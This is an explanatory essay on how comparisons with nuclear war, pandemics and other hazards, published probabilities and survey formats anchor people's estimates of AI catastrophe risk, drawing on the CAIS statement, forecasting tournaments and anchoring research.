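# How comparison to familiar disasters anchors judgments about AI catastrophe

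## Judging a catastrophe that has never happened

An AI catastrophe is harm from artificial intelligence on the scale of mass death, permanent human disempowerment or extinction. None has occurred, but pollsters, forecasters and governments still ask how likely one is and how much effort should go into preventing it. People who answer tend to compare it with dangers they already know, such as nuclear war, a pandemic or climate change. A comparison hazard is a familiar danger that someone names alongside AI. It can make AI look more or less dangerous, and psychologists have found since the 1970s that even an irrelevant number can shift an estimate.

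### No past cases to count

Most risk estimates come from counting past events. To estimate how likely a driver is to crash, an insurer looks at similar drivers in the same city. Those drivers are the reference class, and the share of them who crashed is the base rate. The insurer has to choose the class, but for cars the choice matters little. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the estimate might vary by about 20 percent depending on the data the insurer picks. Asteroid risk is harder to estimate because nobody has recorded an impact big enough to end civilisation. But astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can model how frequency falls as energy rises and extrapolate to large ones.

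Forecasters have neither a record of past AI catastrophes nor physical laws from which to calculate the chance of one, so they have tried comparisons with events such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty lies. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock is more optimistic about forecasting events that look unique. A Greek exit from the euro had no precedent, but a forecaster could compare it with other failed negotiations or forced currency conversions. This is a fair defence of the method for geopolitics, but the forecaster must still choose the comparison class by intuition, and that choice affects the estimate far more for AI than for cars.

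In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants estimated extinction risks and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of predicting other events, gave 0.38 percent. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the estimates of an AI expert at the 75th percentile and a superforecaster at the 25th differed by a factor of at least 100.

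People outside such tournaments also judge risks by likeness, though less formally. Visschers, Meertens and colleagues (2007), in *How does the general public evaluate risk information?*, interviewed people about six risks and found that they often brought up other risks without prompting. A follow-up survey confirmed that people relate unknown risks to known ones, mainly by the category of the risk and less by how dangerous it seems. The study was not about AI, but if the pattern carries over, people's judgments of AI may depend a good deal on whether they group it with computers, weapons or films.

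People can compare a risk to disasters they remember even when nobody mentions one. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* cites 1960s research in which people managing land on flood plains seemed to treat the worst recent flood as the largest loss worth worrying about. Yudkowsky infers that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has no memory of an extinction. He is extrapolating from floods, and the same chapter reports that people greatly overestimate rare causes of death, so it is hard to guess whether people will underestimate or overestimate the risk from AI.

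### The CAIS statement and what it compares

The best-known comparison between AI and other disasters is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, usually called the CAIS statement, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories hold that the world should make reducing the risk of human extinction from AI a "global priority" that belongs "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". They include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted a succinct statement to open up discussion and show how many experts shared the concern.

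Read literally, the sentence is about priority. It gives no probability and doesn't rank an AI disaster against a nuclear war. But the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) is "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and "on scale with" is a claim about size. A reader could take it to mean that the two are about equally likely or about equally bad.

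It helps to distinguish probability, severity and priority. Probability is how likely the event is within some period, and severity is how bad it would be if it happened. Priority is how much attention or money it should get relative to other problems, which depends on the other two, on whether effort would do any good, and on how soon that effort has to start. Someone can consistently believe that extinction from AI is much less likely than another pandemic, would be far worse, and deserves about the same budget. The CAIS statement is about priority, so poll respondents who agree with it haven't said how likely they think extinction is. How much priority it gives AI is also unclear, because, as the research organisation Rethink Priorities points out, "alongside" could mean that AI matters just as much as the other risks, that it belongs in roughly the same class, or merely that it should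 have some place in a broader portfolio.

Experts also rank AI risks differently depending on the question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The 272 experts considered 24 risks from AI over five years. Dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers tied on average severity, at 3.49 out of 5, but the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome and competition 16.6 percent. The margins of error on those two figures overlap, and the threshold for "catastrophic" included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so it covered events much smaller than an AI catastrophe as defined above. Overreliance on AI came eighth when the experts picked the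 three risks that most concerned them and twentieth on severity. Part of that gap may arise because experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise but chose their top concerns from the whole list.

None of this shows a comparison changing one judgment but not another. An Irish study on a different subject comes close. In *Survey instructions bias perceptions of environmental health risks*, Timmons, Papadopoulos and Lunn (2024) asked 800 adults the same questions but told some that the survey concerned environmental risks in general, while for others they added a few words naming electromagnetic fields, the kind that phones and masts emit. The added words raised people's ratings of how likely they were to encounter harmful levels of the fields, and raised the share of an imaginary €100 million budget they spent on the problem from 18.6 to 21.6 percent. Severity ratings showed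 no clear change compared with the general instructions. So survey wording can change the perceived likelihood and priority of a hazard without much changing its perceived severity, at least for an unfamiliar hazard.

### Numbers, hazards and stories

Comparisons also differ in what they give people to work from. Some offer only a number. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published medians from the 2022 tournament will anchor later forecasters, who now know what answer looks respectable. Others name a hazard without a figure, as the CAIS statement does, and readers have to draw on what they already know and feel about pandemics and nuclear war.

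A comparison with nuclear war may also offer advice. The Center's press release recalls J. Robert Oppenheimer's call for international coordination to avoid nuclear war, and quotes the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, as saying that the world has cooperated successfully on nuclear risk and should put the same effort into AI. This uses nuclear war as a precedent for what governments should do, rather than as an item on a list of dangers. Scholars often use it this way too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, though critics such as Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think the differences outweigh the similarities. A person may accept the advice and still reject the idea that the two dangers are equally likely.

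An anchor is a value or example that someone encounters before making a judgment and that pulls the judgment toward it. For example, a buyer who sees a used car priced at £9,000 will tend to offer more than one who sees the same car priced at £6,000. Assimilation is a shift in judgment toward the thing used for comparison, as when a plain hotel room seems smarter because the lobby was grand. Contrast is a shift away from it, as when lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has just left a hot bath. An anchor produces assimilation by definition, but a named hazard can produce either, so its effect is much harder to predict.

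Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives examples of both contrast and assimilation in political polls. In October 2003, 37 percent of Americans favoured legal agreements giving gay couples the rights of married ones, but 45 percent did when the question came straight after one about same-sex marriage. The contrast with marriage presumably made the agreements look like the moderate option. In November 2008, 66 percent thought Republican leaders should work with Barack Obama, but 81 percent did when first asked whether Democratic leaders should work with Republicans. This was assimilation, because the answers to the two questions moved closer together. In the Irish experiment, people whose instructions named carbon monoxide, a gas most of them already feared, rated the other hazards lower. That looks like contrast between dangers, though the researchers treated the finding as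 exploratory.

### How to tell that the comparison did it

To show that a comparison caused a shift in judgment, researchers need to assign wordings to people at random. Pew did this in January 2002. It asked half of a sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic policy or foreign policy, and 52 percent chose domestic policy. It asked the other half to choose between domestic policy and the war on terrorism, and only 33 percent chose domestic policy. Random assignment made the two halves alike in age, politics and everything else, apart from sampling error, so the wording is the only plausible explanation for a gap that large.

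Comparing two separate polls can't show that a change in wording changed people's answers, because the polls may also differ in whom they asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two polls that put the exact wording of the CAIS statement to very different groups. In July 2023, 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed with it, while about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. Agreement differed by about 30 points even though the wording was identical. If one of the polls had left out the statement's mention of nuclear war, readers might have wrongly attributed the gap to that omission.

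Very little of the evidence on comparisons meets this standard for AI. The experiments described so far dealt with American politics and environmental health, and most of the surveys about AI showed every respondent the same sentence. When Rethink Priorities asked people who disagreed with the CAIS statement why they disagreed, many objected to placing AI beside nuclear war and pandemics. But nobody saw a version without that comparison, so we don't know how those people would have answered one. Findings from other hazards give reason to expect that comparisons matter for AI, but they are a weak guide to the size of the effect and sometimes even to its direction.

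### When a shift is a mistake

A changed answer may reflect error or learning. An experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974 shows a clear case of error. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, then asked them what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. As Yudkowsky recounts it, the median answer was 45 percent among people who saw the wheel stop at 65, and 25 percent among those who saw it stop at a low number.

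Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows why this is wrong. To compare two hypotheses, multiply the odds between them before the evidence by this ratio:

probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the second is true

The wheel was equally likely to stop at 65 whether the true share was 20 percent or 50 percent. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the result leaves the odds unchanged and should not change the estimate.

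The frequency of past pandemics may provide some information about the risk of an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor offer a usable criterion: a past case is informative to the extent that the process behind it resembles the process behind the event in question. If the worry is that AI will help somebody make a pathogen, we can learn from past outbreaks how disease spreads and how well governments respond, but not much about how often anyone would make the attempt. If the worry is a system that escapes human control, we can learn very little from them. The same record can therefore justify a sizeable revision to a risk estimate in the first case but almost none in the second.

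The CAIS statement is a harder case because it names pandemics without saying how often they happen. Most readers already knew that pandemics occur, but they may still learn something from the signatures, since it is reasonable to move toward the view of people who know the field. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real risk, and within a few lines it also appeals to the many experts who signed. That appeal would be just as strong if the statement had mentioned no other disaster. To isolate the effect of the comparison, an experimenter would have to keep the signatories fixed and change only the hazards the statement names.

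A shift in judgment counts as bias when the comparison carries no information relevant to that judgment, or when the judgment moves further than the information warrants or in the wrong direction. This has to be checked separately for each judgment. Learning that governments already spend heavily on preventing nuclear war might reasonably change someone's view of what AI safety deserves, but it gives them no reason to think an AI catastrophe more likely. Bias in probability estimates is harder to identify because nobody knows the right answer, so a researcher can seldom call a particular estimate too high or too low. A randomised experiment can still show that two groups with the same relevant information gave different average estimates, which means at least one average is wrong.

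## How a stated number pulls a probability estimate

In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune experiment, people first said whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was above or below the number on the wheel, which was either 10 or 65. They then guessed the percentage. Most later experiments copy this two-step procedure, according to Chapman and Johnson's (2000) review of the field, *Incorporating the Irrelevant*.

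In 1995 Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed a simple measure of how strongly anchors affect answers, the anchoring index:

(median answer after the high anchor − median answer after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

With median guesses of 25 percent after a 10 and 45 percent after a 65, the index for the wheel is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or about 0.36. The index would be 0 if the anchors made no difference and 1 if the answers were as far apart as the anchors. One way to interpret 0.36 is that a person's final answer is a weighted average of 36 percent anchor and 64 percent whatever they would have said without one. On that assumption, both groups would otherwise have said about 34 percent. Confirming this would take a third group with no anchor, to show whether the high number raised the answers or the low number lowered them.

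### Estimating the chance of nuclear war

Anchors may sway guesses about how many African countries belong to the United Nations because few people care about the answer. The psychologist Scott Plous tested whether anchors also work on nuclear war, a subject people have thought and worried about. In *Anchoring and Adjustment*, Plous reports that more than 2,000 people received some version of his survey between January 1985 and May 1987. One group first said whether the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union was greater or less than 1 percent. Another group answered the same question about 90 percent, or 99 percent in one version. Both groups then gave their best estimate of the exact chance. A third group gave an estimate without seeing any number first.

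In every version, people who had seen 1 percent gave lower estimates than the group with no anchor, and people who had seen 90 or 99 percent gave higher ones. Whether the survey asked about a war happening or not happening made no significant difference. The effect also didn't seem to depend on people's familiarity with nuclear issues or their concern about war. Plous's account gives the direction of these shifts but not the group averages, so we can't calculate an anchoring index from it.

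Plous warned that mentioning an extreme figure can undermine the argument it is meant to support. In 1986 a newspaper columnist tried to cast doubt on missile defence by arguing that even a system able to stop 99 percent of Soviet missiles might not be good enough, but the figure made missile defence sound almost perfect. Similarly, an advocate who writes that even a 1 percent chance of extinction from AI would justify drastic action may lower the estimates of readers who would otherwise have guessed 10 percent.

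The closest match to AI catastrophe in the anchoring literature is probably a single series of 1980s surveys about nuclear war, since nobody could look up the answer and the stakes were enormous. Researchers haven't built much on those surveys. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, screened 18,505 search results for research since the Cold War and kept 256 articles. They found renewed interest in the subject but no coherent research community, and only some evidence that the field was moving beyond scattered, one-off studies.

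### Why estimates move

Tversky and Kahneman thought people start at the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. Someone who has just rejected 65 percent might try 60, then 55, and settle on the first figure that seems acceptable. Someone who starts at 10 works upwards and stops at the low end of the acceptable range. If this is right, anchors should matter most where that range is wide, and George Quattrone and colleagues did find larger effects on such questions. The chance of an AI catastrophe would be an extreme case, because well-informed forecasters' estimates have differed by a factor of 100.

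The idea that people start from an anchor and adjust too little has trouble explaining why anchors also work when they are acceptable answers. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack point out in *Anchoring effect* that people then have no reason to adjust. Jacowitz and Kahneman chose high anchors that only 15 percent of an earlier group's estimates had exceeded. When they asked new people whether the true value was higher than the anchor, far more than 15 percent said it was. The anchor had changed people's opinions before they had made any estimate to adjust. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* also reports no evidence that people move in one direction away from an anchor. Adjustment has better support when people come up with the starting point themselves. For example, someone asked for the freezing point of vodka may think of 0°C, realise that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature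 than water, and work downwards.

Another explanation, selective retrieval, is that the anchor affects which facts people remember. To decide whether the African share is above or below 65 percent, they consider whether it might be 65 percent, and facts that fit come to mind, such as the size of the continent. Those facts are still in mind when they make their own estimate. Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested this by asking people to compare the average price of a German car with either 20,000 or 40,000 marks, then timing how quickly they recognised words. People recognised words like "Mercedes" and "BMW" faster after considering the higher price, and the names of cheap cars faster after considering the lower one.

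In *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* (1999), Chapman and Johnson reported five experiments on the idea that an anchor brings to mind information consistent with it. In one, people judging apartments spent more time looking at the good features after a high anchor and at the bad features after a low one. In another, half the participants first listed things they did that affected their health. Everyone then saw an anchor and estimated how many Americans would die of heart disease or cancer over the next ten years. The anchor had more effect on those who had made the lists, presumably because they had more material to select from. Thinking hard about a subject may therefore make an anchor stronger. However, Štěpán Bahník reported in 2021 that anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value.

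A study by Kahneman and Jack Knetsch is also hard to explain by selective retrieval. They asked some Toronto residents whether they would pay $25 to clean up some lakes and protect the fish, and asked others whether they would pay $200. Residents who then estimated the average person's contribution said $14 after the $25 question and $36 after the $200 question. Others estimated what percentage of residents would pay $100, and their answers barely differed, at 24 and 29 percent. If the $200 question had brought to mind reasons to value the lakes, those reasons should have raised both kinds of estimate.

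Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon's theory of scale distortion fits the Toronto result better. They think an anchor changes how large other numbers on the same scale feel, but not the person's idea of the thing being judged. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) illustrates the theory with the weight of a giraffe. A thousand pounds might seem reasonable, but it feels like a lot to someone who has just considered a much smaller weight, so they give a lower figure while still picturing the same giraffe. If the theory applies to AI, someone who says 2 percent after a low anchor might be as worried as someone who says 10 percent after a high one.

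Scale distortion can't be the whole explanation either. In the experiments in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, people saw an anchor, then answered twelve questions involving other values on the same scale before making the relevant estimate. The anchor still affected the estimate, and the number they had considered just before estimating made little difference. If anchors worked by changing how large a number seems, the latest number should have mattered most. Several processes probably contribute. One that applies outside the laboratory is that people may assume nobody would mention a number unless it was roughly right.

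### When the anchor is a disaster without a number

The three explanations lead to different predictions when people are asked to compare AI with nuclear war but aren't told how likely nuclear war is.

Adjustment requires a starting number, which people would have to supply for themselves. They might first estimate how likely nuclear war is, then move up or down for AI but stay too close to that first number. Someone who gives nuclear war a 20 percent chance would then give a higher estimate for AI than someone who gives it 2 percent, even if both held the same beliefs about AI. This resembles the vodka question more than the wheel of fortune, so adjustment is a more plausible explanation here than in most anchoring experiments. If it is the explanation, there should be no effect on people who never think of a probability for nuclear war.

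Selective retrieval can influence an estimate even when no number is stated. People asked whether an AI catastrophe is more or less likely than nuclear war might look for similarities, such as an arms race or the danger of a false alarm. If they think nuclear war is fairly likely, those similarities should raise their estimate for AI. But the facts that come to mind must be relevant to the judgment. Strack and Mussweiler found that a figure for the height of the Brandenburg Gate strongly influenced estimates of its height but had much less effect on estimates of its width. By analogy, a mention of nuclear war that makes people think of ruined cities could make an AI catastrophe seem worse without making it seem much more likely.

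A named hazard can also produce contrast. Brewer and Chapman (2003) tested predictions from the retrieval theory on contrast effects in judgments of health hazards. They found contrast only when people rated the comparison and the target on the same dimension, and only for the first of several targets. If that carries over to AI, a comparison with nuclear war might affect the first question after it but not the rest of the survey.

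Scale distortion predicts that merely mentioning nuclear war won't change people's percentage estimates, because they haven't seen a number that could make other percentages feel larger or smaller. It does predict a change if they have just estimated the chance of nuclear war in percent. It also predicts a change in ratings on a scale from, say, "not serious" to "extremely serious", because extreme examples can change what people take the ends of the scale to mean. People might put nuclear war at the top, which would make AI seem mild by comparison. A survey experiment in which naming nuclear war lowered people's ratings of AI but didn't change their percentages would therefore favour scale distortion over the other two explanations.

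### How well the effect replicates

Anchoring has held up even as many well-known findings in psychology have failed to replicate. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis, combines 2,601 measurements. The average difference between people given a high anchor and people given a low one was 0.825 standard deviations, and it remained large after the researchers corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. If answers follow a bell curve, a gap of that size means the average person given the high anchor gives a higher answer than about 80 percent of people given the low one.

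The effect varied a lot around this average. It was smaller or absent when the number was random, when people had come across it in passing, or when it measured something other than what they were estimating. Incentives for accuracy also seem to reduce it, although older reviews concluded that they did little. The wheel-of-fortune experiment used a random number, which is one of the weaker kinds of anchor, so it is a poor guide to the usual size of the effect.

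Results also depend on what people are judging and who they are. *Anchoring in economics* pooled 53 studies of how much people would pay for something or accept for it, and found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had reported. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* reports a test in which about 850 online participants estimated the population of Chicago after a high or low anchor. The recruitment firm CloudResearch had vetted one group of participants and blocked another, while a third was open to anyone. Anchoring appeared in the vetted and open groups, where it accounted for only 2 to 3 percent of the variation in answers. The researchers did not detect it in the blocked group, perhaps because those participants were too inattentive for the number to affect them.

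### Experts and anchors

Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale tested estate agents in 1987. Dozens of agents visited one of two houses in Tucson, Arizona, and had twenty minutes to look around. They also received a ten-page packet with the usual information, including recent sales nearby. The packets for each house were identical except for its listing price. An independent appraisal had valued the more expensive house at $135,000. The agents' own average appraisals, which Plous reproduces, were as follows:

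| Listing price in the packet | Agents' average appraisal |
|---|---|
| $119,900 | $114,204 |
| $129,900 | $126,772 |
| $139,900 | $125,041 |
| $149,900 | $128,754 |

The appraisals rose by $14,550 between the lowest and highest listing prices. Dividing that by the $30,000 difference in price gives an anchoring index of 0.49, calculated from means instead of medians. But most of the rise came between the two lowest prices, and listing the house at $149,900 instead of $129,900 added less than $2,000. With so few agents, this pattern may be chance, but it is a reason not to treat the index as a constant. Only one agent in ten named the listing price among their three main considerations.

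A listing price contains some information, since sellers have reasons for the price they ask. Birte Englich and Mussweiler gave trial judges a less informative number. The judges, who averaged more than 15 years' experience, read about a rape case in which a computer science student, playing the prosecutor, demanded either 12 or 34 months in prison. Those who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer. That is an index of about 0.35, close to the wheel's. Law students with no experience showed a similar effect.

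Knowledge sometimes protects people from anchoring. In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) had 116 students draw a supposedly random number, which was always 1,930, before estimating how many countries belonged to the United Nations. The number raised their estimates even when they had compared it only with the number of doctors in the phone book, but it had less influence on those who knew more about the subject. This seems to conflict with Plous's finding about familiarity, but a knowledgeable student can remember roughly how many countries there are, while nobody could remember the probability of nuclear war. AI researchers asked about extinction also have no known answer to remember, though years of technical experience may improve their arguments.

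A shift in an estimate needn't change what an expert does. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) note in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors* that irrelevant numbers bias people's estimates of health risks, but that the numbers' effect on decisions, such as whether to treat a patient, was much less clear. Likewise, an official whose estimate of extinction risk from AI rises from 2 to 5 percent may support the same law as before.

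### Published probabilities of AI doom

Researchers and technology executives often state their personal probability of an AI catastrophe, known as p(doom), and many people come across one of these figures before they have formed a view. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how these figures affect people's own estimates, for instance by randomly assigning people to read a low figure, a high figure or none. The experiments described above all concern other subjects.

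There are good reasons to expect a published p(doom) to influence people's estimates. It is a percentage for the same event they are estimating, and it comes from someone who may know more than they do, so it lacks the features that weaken anchors in the meta-analysis. The effect may also last, since Mussweiler found that an anchor still influenced estimates a week later.

How much attention readers pay probably matters too. In one experiment by Wilson and colleagues, doing five pages of calculations with large numbers raised people's later estimates of future cancer cases, while doing one page did not. A headline figure may not affect someone who scrolls past it, but anyone who argues about whether 10 percent is too high has made the comparison that begins most anchoring experiments.

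Even when a reader is right to move toward an expert's figure, other people may mistakenly treat that reader's estimate as independent evidence. Suppose two forecasters would have said 1 percent and 20 percent on their own, but both first read a published figure of 5 percent and give it the weight of 0.36 implied by the wheel experiment. They would now say 2.4 and 14.6 percent. Their estimates are closer only because both forecasters read the same number. A survey that averaged their answers would count the published figure twice.

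An anchor that moves an estimate by only a point or so can still matter a lot when the probability is small. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate was 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among AI experts. With the same weight of 0.36 on the anchor, a person who would otherwise have said 0.1 percent would say 0.2 percent after reading the superforecasters' figure and 1.1 percent after reading the experts'. The two answers differ by less than one percentage point, but the second is more than five times the first. Nobody has shown that people average numbers this way when the probabilities are so low, and they may think in ratios instead. The same uncertainty applies to surveys that mention the odds of being killed by lightning as a guide, because those far lower odds could also act as an anchor.

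## How the answer format and example risks change extinction estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute used lightning as an example risk in a public survey that accompanied its 2022 forecasting tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The survey put some of the tournament's questions to 912 college graduates. Most of them lived in the UK or the US, according to Williams, who wrote up part of the results with the institute. The respondents' median estimates were 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI.

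The institute then questioned the same sample using a different format. People first saw ten reference events, whose known probabilities help people place an unknown one. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People then estimated each extinction risk by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

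The estimated chance of extinction from any cause fell from 5 percent, or 1 in 20, to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The estimate for AI fell from 2 percent, or 1 in 50, to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. With about eight billion people alive, a 5 percent chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths. A 1 in 15 million chance amounts to about 530, fewer than the number of people killed in road accidents worldwide each day.

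People's view of AI relative to other dangers seems to have changed much less. The median for AI was 40 percent of the median for all causes in the original survey and 50 percent in the follow-up. Comparing medians this way is only a rough check, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. But people seem to have moved both answers down the scale together, which fits the theory of scale distortion.

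### What changed between the two surveys

The tournament report describes a follow-up with the same sample, not a randomised comparison, so something other than the new survey could have lowered the answers. Some people may have changed their minds or dropped out in between, but neither is likely to cut a median by a factor of 750,000. When the institute asked superforecasters about extinction from AI again in a later survey, their median fell from 0.38 to 0.225 percent, a factor of less than two.

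It is hard to tell which feature of the new survey changed people's estimates, because the format switched from percentages to odds, a list of very rare events was added as examples, and people were answering the same question a second time. Someone who is asked again and shown such a list might reasonably conclude that the researchers thought the first answer was too high.

Separating the format from the examples would take four groups, and the institute's figures fill only two of the four cells:

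| | No examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a percentage | 5% (AI: 2%) | not asked |
| Answer as "1 in X" | not asked | 1 in 15 million (AI: 1 in 30 million) |

If the top right cell turned out close to 5 percent, that would mean the examples had little effect and the odds format caused the lower estimates. If it turned out tiny, the examples would be enough to lower estimates on their own. The format and the examples might also reinforce each other, since a person who has just read "1 in 300,000" knows how to write a small chance in odds but may struggle to write it as a percentage.

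### Percentages and odds

Some critics of AI risk estimates argue that asking for a percentage inflates the answer. Most percentages people see in daily life, such as a party's chance of winning an election, lie between 1 and 99. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may therefore write 2 or 5, which sound low next to 50, and never consider 0.0001. Asked for odds, the same person might say one in a million, which these critics think is closer to what people believe. The blogger titotal made this argument, and Yarrow (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, cited it as a reason to distrust expert surveys too.

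Experiments on other subjects suggest that a figure seems larger when written as odds than as a percentage. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reports that people saw the same risk as 30 percentage points higher when it was written as "1 in x" than as a percentage. Writing it as "x in 100" or "x in 1,000" added only 11 and 13 points. In *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates*, 534 people judged an increase in immigration. Of those who saw it as "1 in X", 76.5 percent called it high or very high, compared with 54.1 percent of those who saw a percentage.

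Both studies measured how people react to a number someone else chose. The effect should reverse when people choose their own number. If "1 in 1,000" sounds more alarming than 0.1 percent, a person who wants to express very little alarm has to pick a smaller chance when answering in odds. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, which is closer to this case, reports that people in Scotland sometimes gave lower estimates when they said how many slopes or days out of 100 would have an avalanche than when they gave a percentage.

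The direction of the effect fits, but no effect in these studies comes near a factor of 600,000. The smallest risk in the COVID-19 experiment on formats was 0.1 percent, and the researchers saw signs that the gap between formats narrows as risks get smaller. The avalanche study used a slider that accepted only whole numbers, so nobody could give an answer between 0 and 1 in 100. A person filling in "1 in X" can type as many zeros as they like, so the odds format may have allowed the tiny answers without causing people to give them.

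### Examples and scales as hints

Other readers of the tournament report suspected that the examples had caused the drop in estimates. One expected a list of very rare events to lower estimates more than a switch to odds would, and suggested two tests. The first would keep the rare events but write them as percentages, so that lightning became 0.0003 percent. The second would keep the odds but use more common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or death in a car accident (1 in 100). If the examples caused the drop, people in the first test would still give very low estimates. If the odds format caused it, people in the second test would.

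Examples could have this effect because people use a questionnaire to work out what a normal answer looks like. In 1985 the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked German adults how much television they watched each day. Each person chose an answer from one of two lists. The low list ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the high list ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half". Of the people given the low list, 16.2 percent reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5 percent of those given the high list.

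Schwarz's explanation is that people assume the researcher knows roughly how much television the public watches and has put ordinary amounts in the middle of the scale. A person who can't remember their own viewing, but thinks they are fairly typical, ticks an answer near the middle. Estimates of the chance of extinction should be even more open to this influence, because people have no relevant memories to draw on.

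The numbers printed on a scale also affect people's answers. Schwarz and other colleagues later asked people how successful they had been in life, on an 11-point scale. When the scale ran from 0 to 10, 34 percent of people placed themselves between 0 and 5. When it ran from −5 to 5, only 13 percent chose the equivalent points between −5 and 0. People apparently took 0 on the first scale to mean a lack of success, but −5 on the second to mean outright failure.

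Risk communicators use a similar device, the risk ladder, which lists hazards or levels of exposure from least dangerous at the bottom to most dangerous at the top. A householder can find a basement radon reading on the ladder and see which risks are comparable. In the 1990s Peter Sandman, Neil Weinstein and a colleague found that people thought the same risk more threatening when it appeared higher on the ladder. The designer decides where the ladder starts and stops, and so has some control over how frightening the reading looks.

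The institute's ten examples run from a coin flip down to extremely rare events. A person might reason that people do die of lightning and somebody does become president, but humans have never gone extinct, and so put extinction below both. The median of 1 in 15 million is just below the 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes president. If the list had stopped at car accidents, the same reasoning might have produced answers of one in a few hundred or a few thousand. This is a guess about what people were thinking, but it explains the size of the drop more easily than the answer format does.

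The frequency of lightning deaths isn't evidence about AI, so the examples shouldn't change anyone's belief about extinction. They might still improve the answers if people already had a sensible belief but didn't know how to put a number on it. However, the follow-up answer of 1 in 15 million is hard to defend as an estimate. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about 1 in a million over the next century. If that is even roughly right, 1 in 15 million is too low for extinction from every cause combined. The examples may have corrected one error and introduced another. This doesn't show that the earlier answer of 5 percent was right.

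Offering a list of answers may affect which probability people choose. One survey on existential risk asked people to choose from 33 probabilities that AI would ever cause an existential catastrophe. Fourteen of the options were below 10 percent and only two were above 90 percent. A critic who had run another survey, which simply asked for a probability, objected that the list made low answers look more normal than high ones. The low options also came first, though the critic doubted that this made much difference.

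Schwarz's work doesn't clearly predict which way such a list pushes people. The middle option of the 33 was 20 percent, so a person drawn to the middle would give a higher answer than the college graduates' 5 percent. A person who already thought the risk was small could choose from many small numbers, and might settle on 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent. Nobody gave the two versions to randomly chosen halves of one sample, so the complaint is plausible but untested.

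Answer options written in words can also act as hints. Since 2025 the institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts and others who answer regular surveys about AI. One question offered three descriptions of AI in 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. Even the slow one included AI that could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Yarrow objected that no option covered little or no progress, and that people might take the slow description as the least they should expect.

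One of the panel report's authors replied that respondents only had to choose the description that would match best, so the slow option also covered anything slower. The author added that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Both points are fair, but they don't show that the options had no influence. As Yarrow pointed out, answers to a single version of the question can't show that.

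### Whether experts and superforecasters would move as much

The tournament itself asked for percentages. Its questions counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than a tenth of humanity, and as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the medians for all causes. The rows for AI and nuclear war show the answers of specialists in those subjects under "experts":

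| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | College graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% | – |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% | 5% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | – |

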